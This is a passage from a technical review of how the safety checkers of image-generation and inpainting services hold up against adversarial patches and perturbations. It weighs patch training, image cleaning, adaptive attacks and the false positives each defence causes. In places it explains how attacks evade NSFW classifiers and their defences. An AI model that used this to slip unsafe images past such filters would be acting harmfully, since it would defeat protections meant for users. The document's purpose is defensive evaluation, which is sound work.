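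Croce and colleagues think the additional false positives are probably acceptable, but they are considering dataset filtering. The LAION detector helped remove 176 million images, about 3% of the total, from a dataset used to train other models. Losing some harmless images from a collection of billions does little damage. In an image service, however, each false positive means a user is refused a permitted image.

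### Attacks that make the checker block benign images

The same kind of attack can also alter a benign picture so that the checker blocks it. In the two-class test, 56.4% of attacked benign images still passed the FARE detector, compared with 13.1% for the LAION detector and none for the nearest-picture detector with the original CLIP. Only 9.3% passed the combination.

The combined checker blocks an image if either detector flags it, so an attacker must fool both detectors to get an unsafe image through but only one to get a benign image blocked. Adding the LAION detector to the FARE detector raises the share of attacked unsafe images caught from 82.8% to 91.0%, but also raises the share of attacked benign images blocked from 43.6% to 90.7%.

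Users of a text-to-image service have little reason to alter their own benign pictures so that the safety checker blocks them. The risk is more plausible in inpainting, where people upload pictures they found elsewhere. Someone could publish altered photographs so that the service blocks other people's edits of them, and a photographer might do this to protect their work. An attacker could also use such pictures to flood a human review queue. Croce and colleagues regard unsafe images that pass as the more serious problem, which seems right for most services, but a service that sends every blocked image to a reviewer should probably test for both unsafe images that pass and benign images that are blocked.

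In the million-image example, suppose 1% of the benign images (9,900) carry an attack of this kind. The FARE detector would block about 4,300 of them, the LAION detector 8,600 and the combination 9,000, so the robust encoder works better alone than in combination against this threat.

### Why these results do not extend to patches

FARE trains only against small perturbations, so patched images lie far outside anything the encoder learned to resist.

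One way to measure the total size of a change to a picture is to square the change at each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. By that measure, a patch that covers 1% of a picture and changes the pixels there by half the colour range is roughly three times as large as the largest perturbation in Croce and colleagues' training, which changes every pixel by four steps. A patch covering 5% is roughly seven times as large. This difference is a reason not to expect the protection to carry over to patches, though total size doesn't decide whether an attack works.

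*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence, though on ordinary photographs. It reports tests of universal patterns on CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained with FARE and TeCoA at 2/255. The encoders classified images from eight datasets covering subjects such as food, cars and traffic signs. The success rate below is the share of an encoder's normal accuracy that the attack removes, averaged over the datasets. For comparison, the first row gives the study's highest averages for nine encoders without adversarial training.

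| Encoder | Universal small perturbation | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoders | 75.6% | 96.0% |
| FARE | 13.4% | 96.2% |
| TeCoA | 6.6% | 95.8% |

Adversarial training stopped most of the damage from the small perturbation but none from the patch, which destroyed at least 88% of the accuracy on each of the eight datasets. Protection was already weaker against a perturbation whose total size was small but which had no limit at individual pixels. That attack destroyed 58.3% of the FARE encoder's accuracy and 27.0% of TeCoA's. Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is that both encoders were trained only against changes with a limit at every pixel.

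This probably overstates the danger from a background patch. Huang and colleagues did not fix the patch's area, and their patches could cover the object the encoder had to recognise. An attacker who wants to keep the unsafe content visible has less room. The task was also harder than NSFW detection. Some of the datasets have a hundred classes or more, so a modest shift in the embedding may be enough to produce a wrong answer, whereas a checker only has to separate unsafe images from the rest. The encoders were also trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255, half the limit Croce and colleagues used. A FARE-based checker might therefore lose much less than 96% of its accuracy to a small patch in a corner, but after this experiment there is no reason to assume it would be safe.

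*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces CARE, a newer encoder that resists small perturbations better. Under attack at 4/255, it is nearly eight percentage points more accurate than FARE and almost three points more accurate than TeCoA. These gains may carry over to NSFW detection under the same kind of attack, but they are weak evidence about patches, because TeCoA resisted Huang and colleagues' small perturbation about twice as well as FARE and still did no better than FARE against the patch.

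An operator who wants protection from patches would therefore have to include patches, or something like them, in the training. Researchers have trained other image classifiers against several kinds of attack at once, but Huang and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet explored this for CLIP.

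## Training the checker on patched images

FARE trains an encoder on images in which every pixel has changed slightly. Patch training is similar, but the images carry a patch instead. Researchers have tried it on classifiers of everyday objects, faces and traffic signs since at least 2019, often with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. For a safety checker, the effect on benign images probably depends on which training images carry the patches.

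### The min-max problem

Patch training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the patch that most degrades the current checker's performance. The outer step then adjusts the checker's weights so that it classifies the patched images correctly. The search must restart after each adjustment because a different patch may now be the most harmful.

Let x be a training image with the correct label y (safe or unsafe), and let A(x, p, r) be the same image with patch p pasted at position r. The loss L is low when a checker with weights w gives the right verdict and high when it gives the wrong one. Training looks for the weights that achieve

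min over w of { max over p of E[L(w, A(x, p, r), y)] + E[L(w, x, y)] }

where E is the average over training images and positions. The first term is the average loss under the worst single patch. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, call it the universal adversarial risk. The second term is the loss on unaltered images, and it keeps the checker accurate on ordinary pictures.

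If an attacker can make a separate patch for each image, the maximum moves inside the average, and the first term becomes

E[max over p of L(w, A(x, p, r), y)]

The per-image loss is never smaller than the universal loss, since no shared patch can do more damage to an image than the worst patch for that image. A checker that keeps the per-image loss low therefore also resists universal patches, but the reverse need not hold. Per-image training is the more cautious choice, but it trains the checker to resist more than a single reusable patch, which may reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

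The universal version takes a lot of computation to solve, because finding the worst shared patch means testing candidates on many images, and that patch changes whenever the checker's weights do. Metzen and colleagues call the direct solution intractable, so practical methods all approximate it.

### The early experiments

In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues kept a single universal perturbation throughout training and adjusted it slightly after each weight update, which only doubled the training time. They used small perturbations across the whole image rather than patches. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, universal training gave 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 91.8% under a universal attack, compared with 87.3% and 86.1% for per-image training.

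In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained classifiers on images that each contained an adversarial rectangle, placed where it did the most harm. They then tested the classifiers on universal patches of several sizes. One classifier, which recognised the faces of ten people, was trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the picture. With a universal patch of that size, its accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 41.2% for a classifier without patch training. It lost no accuracy on unaltered faces.

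Accuracy was still 97.2% when the patch covered 15% of the picture, but fell to 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. An operator would therefore need to decide in advance how large a patch the checker should withstand. In inpainting, the background can easily fill more than a quarter of the picture.

Wu and colleagues also tested models trained only against small perturbations. On faces, with a patch covering 5% of the picture, the best of these reached 57.4%, below the 80.7% of the classifier with no defence. On traffic signs, the same kind of training helped, reaching 86.9% against 75.9% with no defence. These mixed results are one more reason not to rely on an encoder like FARE against patches.

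In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), Rao, Stutz and Schiele studied the setting closest to a background patch. They kept every patch out of the centre of the image, so that the object stayed visible, and left half of each training batch unpatched. They made a separate patch for each image, covering 6.25% of it. The table gives the results for their best CIFAR-10 model and for the same training method on German traffic signs, next to those of the two earlier studies.

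| Study and images | Attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, robust training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Universal small perturbation | 95.2% | 93.5% | 9.2% | 91.8% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ImageNet | Universal small perturbation | 56.4% | 49.5% | 3.9% | 42.0% |
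| Wu and colleagues, faces | Universal patch, 10% of picture | 99.3% | 99.3% | 41.2% | 97.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, US traffic signs | Universal patch, 10% of picture | 98.4% | 94.7% | 58.6% | 88.4% |
| Rao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Per-image patch outside the centre | 90.3% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Rao and colleagues, German traffic signs | Per-image patch outside the centre | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1.2% | 89.4% |

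On CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on patched images, still failed on almost half the images when each had its own patch. In a test of a universal patch with one target class, its error rate was only 9.1%, about the same as on unaltered images, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary classifier.

Clean accuracy did not fall in three of the six rows, and the largest loss was 6.9 percentage points. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images look so different from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. That is encouraging for a safety checker, but none of these studies reports false positives separately from other errors. When a face classifier confuses two people, the error isn't naturally a false positive or a false negative. But when a safety checker loses accuracy on a service where 99% of images are benign, nearly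 all the new errors could be benign images wrongly blocked.

### Why a few fixed patches are not enough

The form of patch training that takes the least compute is to make a handful of patches once, paste them onto the training images and train as usual. The checker might then learn to ignore only those patches. In that case, an attacker could easily make a new patch that fools the trained checker.

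Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, measured this with a detector that finds and labels everyday objects in photographs. They trained it on 50 patches designed to hide objects from it. On those same patches, the share of objects the detector missed fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When they made new patches against the trained detector, it missed 58.8%, barely better than before. (The measure counts every missed object, including those the detector would have missed without a patch, so the patches did not cause all of the 62.1%.)

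The position of training patches can matter as much as their content. When Rao and colleagues trained a traffic sign classifier with the patch always in one place, its error rate was 3.0% for patches in that place and 85.6% for patches elsewhere. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on rectangles of random pixels, it failed on 99.9% of images under the strongest attack. Pasting ordinary stickers onto unsafe training images is therefore unlikely to protect a checker, however many stickers the operator uses.

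Updating one patch during training is better than keeping it fixed, but Metzen and colleagues found that this can also fail. They applied Shafahi and colleagues' shortcut to Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with patches covering 14% of each picture. The classifier was 41% accurate against one type of universal patch and 9% accurate against another, so testing it on the first type alone would have overstated its robustness.

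Their own method maintains 1,000 patches and updates them along with the model. It gives each patch a different class to imitate, so that the patches don't all exploit the same weakness. Accuracy under the worst of four attacks was 53%, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 55% to 59%, perhaps because the patches kept the model from memorising its training data. The method took a similar amount of computation to other adversarial training.

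A weak test can miss these failures. As Rao and colleagues used more computation to attack one of their patch-trained classifiers, its error rate rose from 16.4% to 57.2%. An operator should therefore test a retrained checker on new patches made against that checker, using far more computation per patch than in training. *The Unseen Adversaries*, a 2026 study of patch detectors, tests seen and unseen patches separately.

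In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on small patches combined with a small perturbation over the whole image. Their person detector reached an average precision of 60.2% against one kind of adversarial clothing, 29.7 percentage points better than earlier defences, and 56.4% against another. Doubling the size of the training patches greatly reduced robustness. Li and colleagues guess that large patches destroy too much of the object. A background patch leaves the unsafe content visible, so a checker might cope with larger training patches, but nobody seems to have tried this.

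*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a related method, training on images with masked regions instead of patches.

### An NSFW detector trained on attacked images

*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) comes closest to applying adversarial training to a text-to-image safety system. Its detector takes both the prompt and the image as input. CLIP turns each into features, another layer relates the two, and a classifier labels the pair safe or unsafe.

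The dataset contains a million pairs of prompts and images, half safe and half NSFW. The safe half combines 400,000 synthetic images from an existing collection with 100,000 photographs from MSCOCO. The NSFW half has 480,000 images generated for the dataset with two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL, plus 20,000 attacked examples from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that makes limited changes to both the prompt and the image. None of the images contain patches.

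With this training, MMA-Diffusion's success rate was 2.2% with one attempt and 3.8% with four, compared with 54.2% and 80.4% against Stable Diffusion's own checker. However, the detector had been trained on this type of attack. Muneer and Woo report no attack made specifically against the new detector, and the results on fixed patches show how much such an attack can matter.

On pictures from human-written prompts, the detector had an accuracy of 92.3%, a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 92.9%. Muneer and Woo give no false positive rate, but these figures imply that about 332 of every 1,000 test pictures were unsafe. The detector would then catch about 308 of those and wrongly block about 53 of the 668 benign ones, a false positive rate of about 8%.

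The same calculation for an earlier detector, which Muneer and Woo call Multi-head SC, gives a false positive rate of about 4% and a recall of only 78.6%. Both estimates are rough, because the two detectors should have been tested on the same pictures, yet the published figures imply that 33% were unsafe in one case and 28% in the other. The new detector catches more unsafe pictures and probably blocks more benign ones, but with results at only one setting for each, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from a stricter threshold.

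The dataset could also cause false positives that this test might not reveal. All 20,000 attacked pairs are unsafe, so the detector has no examples of an altered picture that is still benign. The choice of generators may be a larger problem, because every unaltered NSFW picture came from SDXL Lightning or SDXL Turbo, while the safe ones came from existing collections. The detector could partly learn to recognise the generator, and it might then block too many harmless pictures on a service that runs SDXL Turbo. Muneer and Woo did not test for this, and they say the safe examples need more variety.

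### When the checker treats a patch as evidence

Attackers have good reason to patch unsafe pictures but little reason to patch benign ones. An operator who copies this pattern will patch only the unsafe training images. The checker can then learn that a patch means "unsafe", since that rule gives the right answer for every patched image in training. On a real service, the checker might block a benign picture because it contains a logo, a sticker or a collage.

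No published study appears to have measured this risk in a safety checker, so it is an inference. The early experiments mostly avoided it by patching images of every class, so a patch on a traffic sign did not indicate which sign it was.

A short calculation shows how strong the clue can be. Let u be the share of unsafe training images that carry a patch and b the share of benign ones. Seeing a patch multiplies the odds that the image is unsafe by

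u / b

Suppose the training set has equal numbers of benign and unsafe images. If 20% of the unsafe images and 1% of the benign ones carry a patch, a patched image is 20 times as likely to be unsafe as benign, so about 95% of patched images are unsafe. If no benign images carry one, every patched image is unsafe, and the checker can classify it from the patch alone. The patch stops predicting the label only when the two shares are equal, so the obvious remedy is to patch benign images equally often and label them safe.

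Safe and unsafe training images need to carry the same patches. Ordinary per-image training would give each unsafe image a patch that makes it look safe, and each safe image a patch that makes it look unsafe. The checker could then learn to predict the correct label from the type of patch alone. Putting every patch on both safe and unsafe images removes this shortcut. Including some patches that make safe images look unsafe is also worthwhile, since an attacker may want to cause wrongful blocks.

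Work on object detectors gives some reason to take the problem seriously. Li and colleagues warn that if a patch always sits in the same place relative to an object, a detector can use the patch to locate the object, so they randomise the patch's position. The detector that Lee and colleagues trained had an average precision of 0.468 on unaltered photographs but 0.755 on photographs with the familiar patches, which should have been harder. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. The second test may have reused photographs from training, or the detector may have learned to treat the patches as clues.

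The same study found a small increase in false alarms on unaltered images. Precision fell from 0.744 to 0.709, so the detector made about 41 false detections for every 100 correct ones, up from 34. Recall rose from 0.596 to 0.608, which suggests that the change came partly from the detector becoming less strict about what counts as an object.

Metzen and colleagues saw false alarms of another kind in a traffic light detector trained with a single changing patch. Under attack, the detector still found nearly all the real lights it would have found otherwise, but it also reported nonexistent lights on or near the patch. Its mean average precision, which falls when a detector reports things that don't exist, was 0.41 on clean images and 0.26 under attack. One version of their method kept it at 0.38 under attack. Testing a safety checker only on unsafe images could miss the same fault.

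Treating a patch as a sign of an attack causes few false positives if the checker reacts only to adversarial patterns, because few harmless pictures contain them. If the checker also reacts to a bright logo in the corner, it will block harmless pictures. A test of false positives therefore needs pictures with ordinary logos as well as pictures with adversarial patches.

Patch training could also leave out the labels. An operator could train a copy of the encoder to give a patched image the same embedding that the original encoder gives the unpatched one, as FARE does with small perturbations. This training would treat safe and unsafe images alike, so a patch could not become a sign of either. It would still need many changing patches, and nobody appears to have tested it on an NSFW checker.

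Whichever method an operator chooses, testing on the usual benign photographs may miss the added false positives. Suppose 5% of benign images contain a logo, a sticker or a collage, and patch training raises the false positive rate on them from 2% to 20%. The overall rate then rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but that means 891 more wrongful blocks among 99,000 benign images. A test set without such images would show no increase.

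A better test would run the checker on three versions of each benign picture: the original, one with an ordinary logo or sticker, and one with a new adversarial patch. Because the rest of the picture stays the same, comparing the verdicts would show the effect of each addition. With 1,000 pictures and a false positive rate of 2%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That is precise enough to detect a jump to 20%, but detecting an increase of half a percentage point would take many more pictures.

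## Cleaning the image before it is checked

Preprocessing alters each picture before it reaches the checker and leaves the checker unchanged. An operator can alter the whole picture, for example by compressing or blurring it, or look for a suspicious area and remove only that. Either way, the checker classifies a different picture from the one the user would receive, which may also change its result on a benign picture.

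### Altering the whole picture

JPEG compression is a cheap way to do this. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, describe how it works:

1. Convert the picture from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Shrink the colour channels and divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Express each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine.
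4. Divide the strength of each pattern by a constant and round it to a whole number, so that weak patterns disappear.

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of those around it. Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to a few levels. Total variation minimisation redraws the picture with as little small-scale variation as possible. An operator can also add random noise, which may mask a weak pattern.

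All of these methods work better against small perturbations than against patches. For example, if bit-depth reduction leaves eight levels, they are about 36 steps apart on the 255-step scale. If the original values are evenly spread, a change of eight steps alters the rounded value of only about 22% of pixels, while a patch that changes a pixel by 100 steps always moves it by at least two levels. Attackers of content filters do not need to keep their changes small, so *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) allows changes that are obvious to a viewer, provided the content stays recognisable.

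Naseer and colleagues tested these methods on an ImageNet classifier. In one test, each picture had its own patch near the border, away from the main object. In another, 1,000 pictures carried a universal patch that made the undefended classifier label them as toasters.

| Cleaning method | Accuracy, no attack | Own patch, 2% of picture | Own patch, 4% of picture | Universal patch, 10% of picture |
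|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 72.8% | 13.4% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Total variation minimisation | 70.2% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 45% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% | 49.1% |

Bit-depth reduction and total variation minimisation barely helped. The median filter did much better, probably because these patches were mostly fine noise, so a smoother patch might survive it. Every method also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by three to six percentage points.

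A generative model can clean the image more thoroughly. Diffusion purification adds random noise until fine details disappear, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and fill in plausible detail. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested two purifiers against AutoAttack, a standard set of small-perturbation attacks. AutoAttack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, and both purifiers restored much of it.

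Patches are harder to purify. In an example from *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), a patch remained after purification at noise ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, while ratios of 0.7 and 0.9 damaged the structure of the whole picture. That much damage might prevent a safety checker from recognising unsafe content.

In inpainting, Stable Diffusion compresses the uploaded picture with an encoder, edits the compressed version and decodes the result, which loses some detail. A patch that still fools the checker in the output has therefore already survived one lossy re-encoding, so JPEG compression would probably do less against it than the table suggests. This does not hold if the service pastes the original pixels back around the edited region, because the patch in the output has then not been re-encoded.

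Even small perturbations can withstand this kind of treatment. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) studies perturbations that artists or others might add to stop a model learning from their pictures, and reports that they remained effective after noise, blur, JPEG compression and resizing.

### uGuard, a test on unsafe images

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on cleaning unsafe images in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, which presents uGuard, a defence designed for social networks. Their attacks used small perturbations, not patches. To show the need for a defence, they first tested five available detectors on 50 sexually explicit images. They made the attacks on a substitute classifier because four of the detectors were closed. The table gives the share of images each detector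 caught.

| Detector | No attack | Square Attack | Square Attack, then blur | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 80% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 84% | 6% | 4% | 56% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 90% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Microsoft Azure | 96% | 68% | 94% | 90% |
| Google SafeSearch | 90% | 76% | 76% | 88% |

Bethany and colleagues write that over 60% of the attacked images evaded detection, but the average in their table is 46%. With only 50 images, each one counts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The fall from 84% to 6% for Yahoo's detector is too large to put down to the small sample.

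The blur was meant to strengthen the attack, but the experiment also serves as a test of blurring as a defence. Blur restored most of the lost detections for Azure and many for Amazon, made no difference for Google and made Clarifai worse, so an operator would have to test it on their own checker. Blur was not tested on unattacked images, safe or unsafe.

uGuard rebuilds the fine detail of every picture it receives:

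1. A filter splits the picture into a smooth part and a part that contains the fine detail.
2. A classifier trained on attacked images extracts the picture's features and finds the class of training images with the most similar ones.
3. uGuard rebuilds the fine detail from a dictionary of small patterns, which it learned from clean images of that class.
4. It adds the rebuilt detail to the smooth part, and the classifier judges the result.

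If x_low is the smooth part, d_m the dictionary patterns and r_m the weights that say where and how strongly each appears, the cleaned picture is

x_rec = x_low + Σ d_m ∗ r_m

where ∗ stands for convolution, which places copies of a pattern across the picture. The attacker's fine detail should disappear because the dictionary contains only patterns from clean images. However, x_low passes through unchanged. A patch with large blocks of colour would leave much of itself there.

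If the cleaned picture looks unsafe, uGuard covers the offending regions and checks it again. A text-to-image service could simply block it.

Bethany and colleagues compared uGuard with an ordinary classifier on three categories of image. The table covers two known attacks, which they used in training, and two unknown attacks, which they did not. Each figure for known or unknown attacks is the average for the two attacks in that group.

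| Category | No attack, ordinary classifier | No attack, uGuard | Known attacks, ordinary classifier | Known attacks, uGuard | Unknown attacks, ordinary classifier | Unknown attacks, uGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 93% | 90% | 44% | 88% | 6% | 86% |
| Cyberbullying | 91% | 96% | 53% | 95% | 4% | 92% |
| Self-harm | 95% | 91% | 54% | 89% | 5% | 89% |

The paper's headline result is that uGuard can "successfully reconstruct 90.94% of unsafe images". This figure matches uGuard's average accuracy on the known attacks, so it seems to measure how often the classifier was right rather than how faithfully uGuard rebuilt the images.

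uGuard's design assumes that the operator knows which types of attack to expect. The results on unknown attacks are encouraging, but those attacks were also small perturbations. Bethany and colleagues themselves claim only that uGuard is suitable for known attacks, and a patch is much further from anything in its training.

The team reports no false positive rate for uGuard on safe images, and the accuracy figures may not include any safe images. All 18 of uGuard's published percentages correspond to a whole number of images out of 151, and another test in the paper used 151 unsafe images per category. If this test did too, "accuracy" means recall. Outsiders can't easily measure the false positive rate themselves, because the team's *USENIX’23 Artifact Appendix* (2023) provides the code but neither the datasets nor the trained models.

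An earlier paper, *Adaptive Clustering of Robust Semantic Representations for Adversarial Image Purification* (Silva, Das and colleagues, 2022), introduced the reconstruction method and tested it on two NSFW classifiers. For the classifier without adversarial training, cleaning raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 5.8% to 80.8% and left accuracy on unattacked images at 94.2%. For the adversarially trained classifier, cleaning raised accuracy under the same attack from 53.8% to 82.7% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 86.9% to 83.9%.

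Those are overall accuracies, so they don't show how many of the errors were false positives. If half the test images were benign and all the additional errors were on those images, the second classifier's false positive rate would have risen by six percentage points. Even where accuracy stayed at 94.2%, false positives could have risen if misses fell by the same number. Silva and colleagues also found that their method fails when a perturbation is strong enough to affect the smooth part of a picture, which is another reason to doubt that it would remove a patch.

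### Finding the patch and removing it

Because a patch is confined to one area, a defence can try to find that area and leave the rest of the picture alone. Local gradient smoothing, the method that Naseer and colleagues proposed, relies on the sharp changes between neighbouring pixels in many patches:

1. Measure how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and scale the results to run from 0 to 1. Call this g(x).
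2. Divide the picture into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels.
3. Keep g(x) in windows where its average exceeds 0.1, and set it to 0 elsewhere.
4. Multiply each pixel by 1 − λg(x), where λ sets the strength of the smoothing and λg(x) may not exceed 1.

At the strongest setting, λ = 2.3, any pixel in a suspicious window turns black if its g(x) is above about 0.43. In the tests described above, accuracy was 70.9% with a 2% patch and 69.4% with a 4% patch, and the classifier correctly labeled 90.5% of the pictures with the universal patch. Accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 75.6% to 71.1%. A weaker setting, λ = 1.5, lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 2.9 points, but accuracy with the 4% patch was 55.7%.

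Segment and Complete, from Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, learns what patches look like. A small network first marks each pixel that it judges to be part of a patch. Its training includes patches designed to fool it. A second step then fills in the shape, since an attacker may have hidden part of the patch from the network. For a square patch of side s, it considers every possible square M of that size and covers the whole of M if

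(number of pixels where the marks and M differ) / s² ≤ γ

Finally, the method blacks out the covered area. With a 100 by 100 patch and γ = 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), the network could misjudge up to 2,000 pixels and the second step would still cover the entire patch. The guarantee holds only if the defender has allowed for the patch's shape and size and the network misjudges no more pixels than that.

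Liu and colleagues tested the method on a detector of everyday objects. With the defence, the detector's mean average precision was 45.0% against 100 by 100 patches, about 31 points higher than without it, and stayed at 49.0% on unattacked pictures.

Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. If p_i is the share of pixels in a window that have brightness i, the entropy is

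H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A plain blue sky has an entropy close to 0, while a window with all 256 brightness levels in equal numbers has an entropy of 8. *SpaNN* (2025) sets out Jedi's steps:

1. Slide a window across the picture and make a map of its entropy.
2. Keep the areas above a threshold, which depends on typical values for clean pictures.
3. Use an autoencoder, a network that has learned the shapes of patches, to turn the scattered areas into a complete outline.
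4. Fill the outlined area with content that fits its surroundings, and classify the result.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and undoes up to 94% of successful attacks. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes a related detector that measures how much an image's entropy changes when its bit depth is reduced.

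*DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model both to find and to replace the patch. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so a patch shows up as an area that doesn't fit. DIFFender marks that area, regenerates it and sends the repaired picture to the classifier. It also tunes the text prompts that guide the two steps. Since only the marked area changes, DIFFender can replace a patch completely without damaging the rest of the picture.

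Each of these methods did well in its designers' own tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared them under the same conditions, using universal patches that hide people from 11 object detectors. The table gives average precision for finding people. NutNet, another defence that uses a generative model, had the best average of the nine defences in this test.

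| Defence | Average over 11 detectors | Worst case | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | not given | not applicable |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12.2 seconds |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 seconds |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 seconds |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.8 seconds |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 seconds |

Local gradient smoothing, the oldest and simplest of the four main methods, had the best average. It would need about 23 hours of computing time to clean 100,000 pictures on the hardware that Zheng and colleagues used, compared with 340 hours for DIFFender. DIFFender's 12 seconds per picture is probably too slow for a commercial image service.

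Patches that look like natural objects were harder to remove. Against one such type, Segment and Complete left average precision unchanged at 73.5%, and DIFFender lowered it to 67.5%. These patches were also much weaker attacks than the best-known ordinary patches, which reduced average precision to between 34% and 44%. Zheng and colleagues argue that the defences fail because they were trained on different patches, not because natural-looking patches contain less fine detail. Retraining Segment and Complete on a broader collection of patches raised its result on one unfamiliar type from 4.2% to 71.3%.

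### Attackers who know about the cleaning

Many tests of preprocessing use attacks designed against the classifier alone. These tests overstate the protection, because a real attacker may know about the cleaning step and look for a pattern that survives it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore treats an adaptive attack as necessary in any evaluation. The attack must be designed after the defence is final, and any later change to the defence requires a new attack. The paper also recommends checking, for each image, whether any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a checker on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30. The checker's robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who can choose between them.

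Naseer and colleagues ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence, on 1,000 images with a patch covering 2% of each. The attack succeeded on 88% of images without a defence, 83% with bit-depth reduction, 78% with total variation minimisation, 75% with the median filter, 73% with JPEG compression and 18% with local gradient smoothing. The median filter had seemed effective when the attacker didn't know about it. *DIFFender* also reports that JPEG compression and smoothing lost much of their robust accuracy under adaptive attacks.

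Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. They conclude that no standard attack is a sufficient test, and that each defence needs an attack designed for it.

The newer comparison of patch defences supports this. In it, Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed Segment and Complete, which Liu and colleagues had reported could withstand strong adaptive attacks. They also found local gradient smoothing fairly easy to bypass, since not every effective patch has sharp local changes. Jedi was harder to bypass because low-entropy patches tend to be weaker. DIFFender's random noise also made it harder to attack, though a hard-to-find attack may still exist.

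By this standard, the evidence on NSFW images is thin. Silva and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the reconstruction, and Bethany and colleagues describe no attack designed against uGuard as a whole. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, the AutoAttack examples also appear to target only the classifier. One remedy is to train the cleaning step on attacks against the complete system. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that this improves robustness, and notes that most preprocessing defences are instead trained on attacks generated without taking the defence into account.

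### How cleaning causes false positives and misses

Cleaning the whole image changes the score of every benign image. Even if it raises as many scores as it lowers, false positives increase, because far more benign images lie just below the threshold than just above it. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a false positive rate of 1%, if cleaning added random variation with half the standard deviation of the original scores, the rate would rise to about 1.9%. If cleaning instead raised every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the rate would rise to about 2.1%. The operator can undo the increase by choosing a new threshold based on cleaned benign images, but the checker would then miss more unsafe images.

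uGuard has two further possible sources of false positives. It runs separate classifiers for its three categories, so if each wrongly flagged a different 2% of benign pictures, the total would be 6%. It also rebuilds detail from the class that a picture most resembles. A benign swimsuit photograph that happens to resemble the explicit class would receive detail learned from explicit images, which could push its score higher still. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

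Methods that look for a patch change fewer benign pictures, but they can mistake ordinary detail for a patch. None of the studies here tested text, foliage or patterned fabric separately, so these examples are inferred from how the methods work. Local gradient smoothing smooths any window whose average gradient exceeds 0.1. If a fifth of the pixels in a window of black text lie on edges with gradients near 1, the average is about 0.2, so the method would smooth the text. Dense leaves and checked cloth could exceed the threshold too.

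Jedi would probably treat text differently, because pure black-and-white text has only two brightness levels and its entropy can't exceed 1 bit, whereas leaves or a printed fabric with many shades can come much closer to 8 bits. Segment and Complete might mistake posters or square logos for patches if they resemble those it was trained on, and its second step would then enlarge the mistake to a whole square. DIFFender may mark anything its diffusion model reproduces badly, such as small lettering.

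Mistaking a person for a patch is more serious. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, a defence that did well on digital images, did worse on photographs of printed patches, where it often removed people. In a safety checker, the same mistake could remove the unsafe content and let the picture through.

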